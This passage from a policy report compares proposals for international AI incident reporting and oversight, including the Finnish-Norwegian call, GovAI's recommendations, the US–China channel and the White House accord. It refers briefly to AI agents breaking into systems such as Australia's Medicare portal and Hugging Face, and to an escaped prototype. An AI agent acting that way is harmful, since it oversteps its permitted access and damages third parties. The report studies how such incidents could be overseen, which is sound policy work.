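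The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has already coordinated regulators over one frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos. In April it gathered information from its members about the model's risks so that regulators and central bankers could judge the threat of autonomous cyberattacks (Claims Journal, 2026). The public record of the summer's incidents contains no similar warning, though the FSB's work covered only finance and a risk that was already known. In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI and "strongly encouraged" their directors to consider them.

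### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on 21 September for international control of frontier models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

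The proposed institution would therefore meet when a model had become too capable, whether or not an incident had occurred. An agent of ordinary ability that broke into a ministry might not cross any threshold. The request to share incident reports is closer to what regulators lacked in July, but it sets no deadline and names no recipient. In the Danske case, many supervisors argued that similar duties to cooperate were too vague to support a finding of breach.

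The call does not commit the governments that sign it to anything specific. It launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them. By 25 September, 26 countries supported it, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

### The EU's diplomacy

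The EU wants a global agreement on AI and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, it renewed the effort after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, hoping that a weakened President Trump would make a deal more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening for talks with Congress about worldwide rules, but warned that progress would be slow.

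The Commission has not said publicly what such a pact would require countries to do. One difficulty is that countries outside a strict regime benefit from it without joining, as the model of banking unions described earlier predicts. If developers make their models safer everywhere to satisfy the EU, the United States gains some of that safety without signing the pact.

The Commission could take a smaller step that might help sooner, by signing the confidentiality agreements that the AI Act allows with countries like Australia and Canada. This would need no new institution and no American consent. The agreements would cover only what developers had told the AI Office, but that could still have helped in the summer of 2026, when the Office heard about OpenAI's agents seven weeks before Australia did.

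### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine national governments and the European Commission have a more technical channel, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada, and its priorities were research, testing, guidance and bringing in more countries. The members run joint tests of models and compare methods, which could help them agree on what an evaluation shows.

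The network was not designed to handle incidents. Its members have no power over one another, and most of the institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. For example, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Anthropic did not give Britain's institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

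An institute can freely share a test method, but it may need the developer's permission to share results, and it can't share logs it hasn't received. The AI Office is an exception because it can demand documents, but professional secrecy restricts what it may pass on. In the economic models of bank supervision, raw records were worth more than opinions because the recipient could check them, but the network mostly lacks the records that would matter in an incident.

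It could still serve as a directory. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI emailed another Australian agency. If each member named an office that answered at any hour, a foreign counterpart or a developer would at least know where to send a warning.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in late September to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks, according to the government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Officials had previously discussed giving each other early warning of threats, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. The quoted statements did not define an incident, set a deadline, oblige either side to use the channel or mention passing warnings to other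 countries.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis begins. The collapse of Fortis supports this, because the Dutch finance ministry barely knew whom to call in Brussels. But the Dutch and Belgian supervisors spoke often and still disagreed about how urgent the danger was, so regular contact does not guarantee agreement.

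### The White House accord

On 29 September the US president, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, and describe the accord as part of a growth in self-governance by AI companies.

The accord binds its signatories politically, and foreign governments are not parties to it. If an audit found that an agent had entered a hospital network in Spain, Spain would have no right under the accord to see the result. The accord could still protect people abroad if the six companies applied the controls everywhere and the American government insisted on them, including when only foreigners were at risk. Similarly, when Ireland persuaded Meta to pause its AI training in 2024, the pause protected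 the whole European Economic Area.

### EU staff inside the laboratories

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI laboratories. Such a team could see a warning sign, like the one OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, before the company decides whether it is reportable.

Most of the relevant laboratories are in the United States, so the inspection teams would need the companies' agreement, and the American government would at least have to tolerate them. The teams would also depend on what engineers showed them. One precaution from bank supervision is to use mixed teams that answer to a central authority, as the European Central Bank does in its inspections, because inspectors close to one bank or country may not inspect thoroughly.

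Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She suggests that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and require them to explain each choice. OpenAI, for instance, counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another developer could choose differently, and the two companies' results would then not be comparable.

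### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most detailed plan concerns what developers must report. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September. It is addressed to policymakers in the EU and the American states. Under its recommendations, lawmakers would:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
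3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The first two recommendations would close that gap and largely settle the European dispute over whether the AI Act covers escaped prototypes. They would also have made OpenAI's sighting in late May reportable, at least if the law clearly defined a near miss.

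The third proposal addresses a weakness in the Hugging Face inquiry, where two outside organisations could examine OpenAI's models only because the company agreed. GovAI says the year's voluntary incident investigations produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU has no general duty to commission an independent investigation, though the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Better tracing would help most when the victim detects an attack but doesn't know whose agent is responsible, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

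A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it reports an incident promptly and honestly. Competition authorities have long offered cartel members a similar bargain, called leniency. Protection in one country does little for a company if a regulator elsewhere can use the same report to fine it, so the European competition network restricts how an authority can use a confession it receives from another. An AI safe harbour would need a similar promise from every regulator that received the report.

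The other problem is that an AI developer often has no accomplice, whereas leniency works partly because each cartel member fears that another will confess first. The nearest substitute is the risk that a victim or researcher will publish first, and that risk was smallest in cases like Australia's, where nobody outside the company had noticed. Lawmakers would probably have to combine a safe harbour with a substantial penalty for failing to report.

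None of the seven recommendations would require one regulator to warn another. If every country adopted them, each would receive better reports, but a country whose systems an AI agent had entered might still have to wait for the developer to contact it.

### Australia's response

Australia has concentrated on the breach of its own systems. Neither its taskforce nor the parliamentary committee that is to question OpenAI can compel a foreign regulator to share what it knows. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. News of the breach reached his office two days before the call was published, and he disclosed the breach two days after publication, in New York on 23 September local time. His government was therefore asking for shared incident reports before it had disclosed the breach.

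His government's experience also supports a staffed contact point for incoming warnings, which would be cheaper than any new institution. OpenAI's email spent days in an inbox and passing between offices, and a better duty to report would not have shortened that delay. The gaps in the EU's list of AI Act contact points are a similar weakness.

As described so far, none of these plans gives a new international body the power to order a developer to stop a model.

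| Proposal | What it would create | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | A body that evaluates models before release | Not settled | Canada is discussing it with other governments |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Possibly an international institution for standards and verification | Nobody yet | 26 countries had joined by 25 September |
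| EU diplomacy | A global agreement on AI | Countries that sign it | Talks through the G7, G20 and UN |
| AI safety institutes | Joint research and testing | Nobody | Existing network, with no formal role in incidents |
| US–China channel | A line for AI incidents | The two governments | Agreed in September |
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies, through their own commitments | Signed in September |
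| Hungary's plan | EU safety teams inside laboratories | Frontier developers | Proposed |
| Australia's taskforce | A national inquiry | Nobody abroad | Set up after the breach became known |
| GovAI's recommendations | Wider reporting duties and independent investigations | Frontier developers | Published in September |

### Objections

The United States is the largest obstacle to a global body. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly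 to the Security Council*, 2026).

The United States may accept an exchange of warnings while refusing a body that sets rules for American companies. It agreed to the channel with China within days of that speech, and it has belonged to the FSB since 2009. Other countries could build a network without the United States, but that network would lack the home authority for most frontier developers.

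Secrecy about national security is harder to overcome. A full account of an AI break-in can reveal an unpatched flaw, a method of attack or how capable a model is at hacking, and intelligence agencies may be using the same model. Governments have good reason to withhold those details, especially from rivals, but they could still send a short first notice giving the date, the type of system affected and whether the agent may still be active. Australia, for example, did not need to know OpenAI's attack methods in August to start checking its portal.

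Companies raise a similar concern about trade secrets. Logs may contain customers' data and details of unreleased models, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak or a lawsuit. The European competition network handles this by limiting how authorities may use the evidence they exchange. Those limits depend on shared rules and courts that can enforce them. Similar limits between the EU and Australia would therefore require a negotiated agreement, and they may be impossible between the United States and China.

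More reporting could also overburden regulators and victims. In the hypothetical Calder case, one faulty piece of software led to sixteen reports to nine offices, and a global body could add a seventeenth. Reporting near misses would add more, since developers may see far more suspicious agent behaviour than actual break-ins. Having developers file once and requiring the recipient to forward the report would reduce the burden and stop developers from deciding which countries hear first, but authorities would still need staff to read the reports.

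The last objection is that a global body would slow down authorities that can already act. Italy suspended ChatGPT ten days after its data leak, and no international body would have agreed on that order so quickly. The Italian authority also lost its WhatsApp case when the Commission extended its own case to Italy. None of the proposals would take away national powers, so this danger is smaller than critics of global governance suggest. But authorities might choose to wait for the body's opinion, much as Hamburg's regulator dropped its urgent case over Meta's AI training instead of acting alone. Such delays would be least likely if the body's founding text stated that members could act first and consult afterwards.
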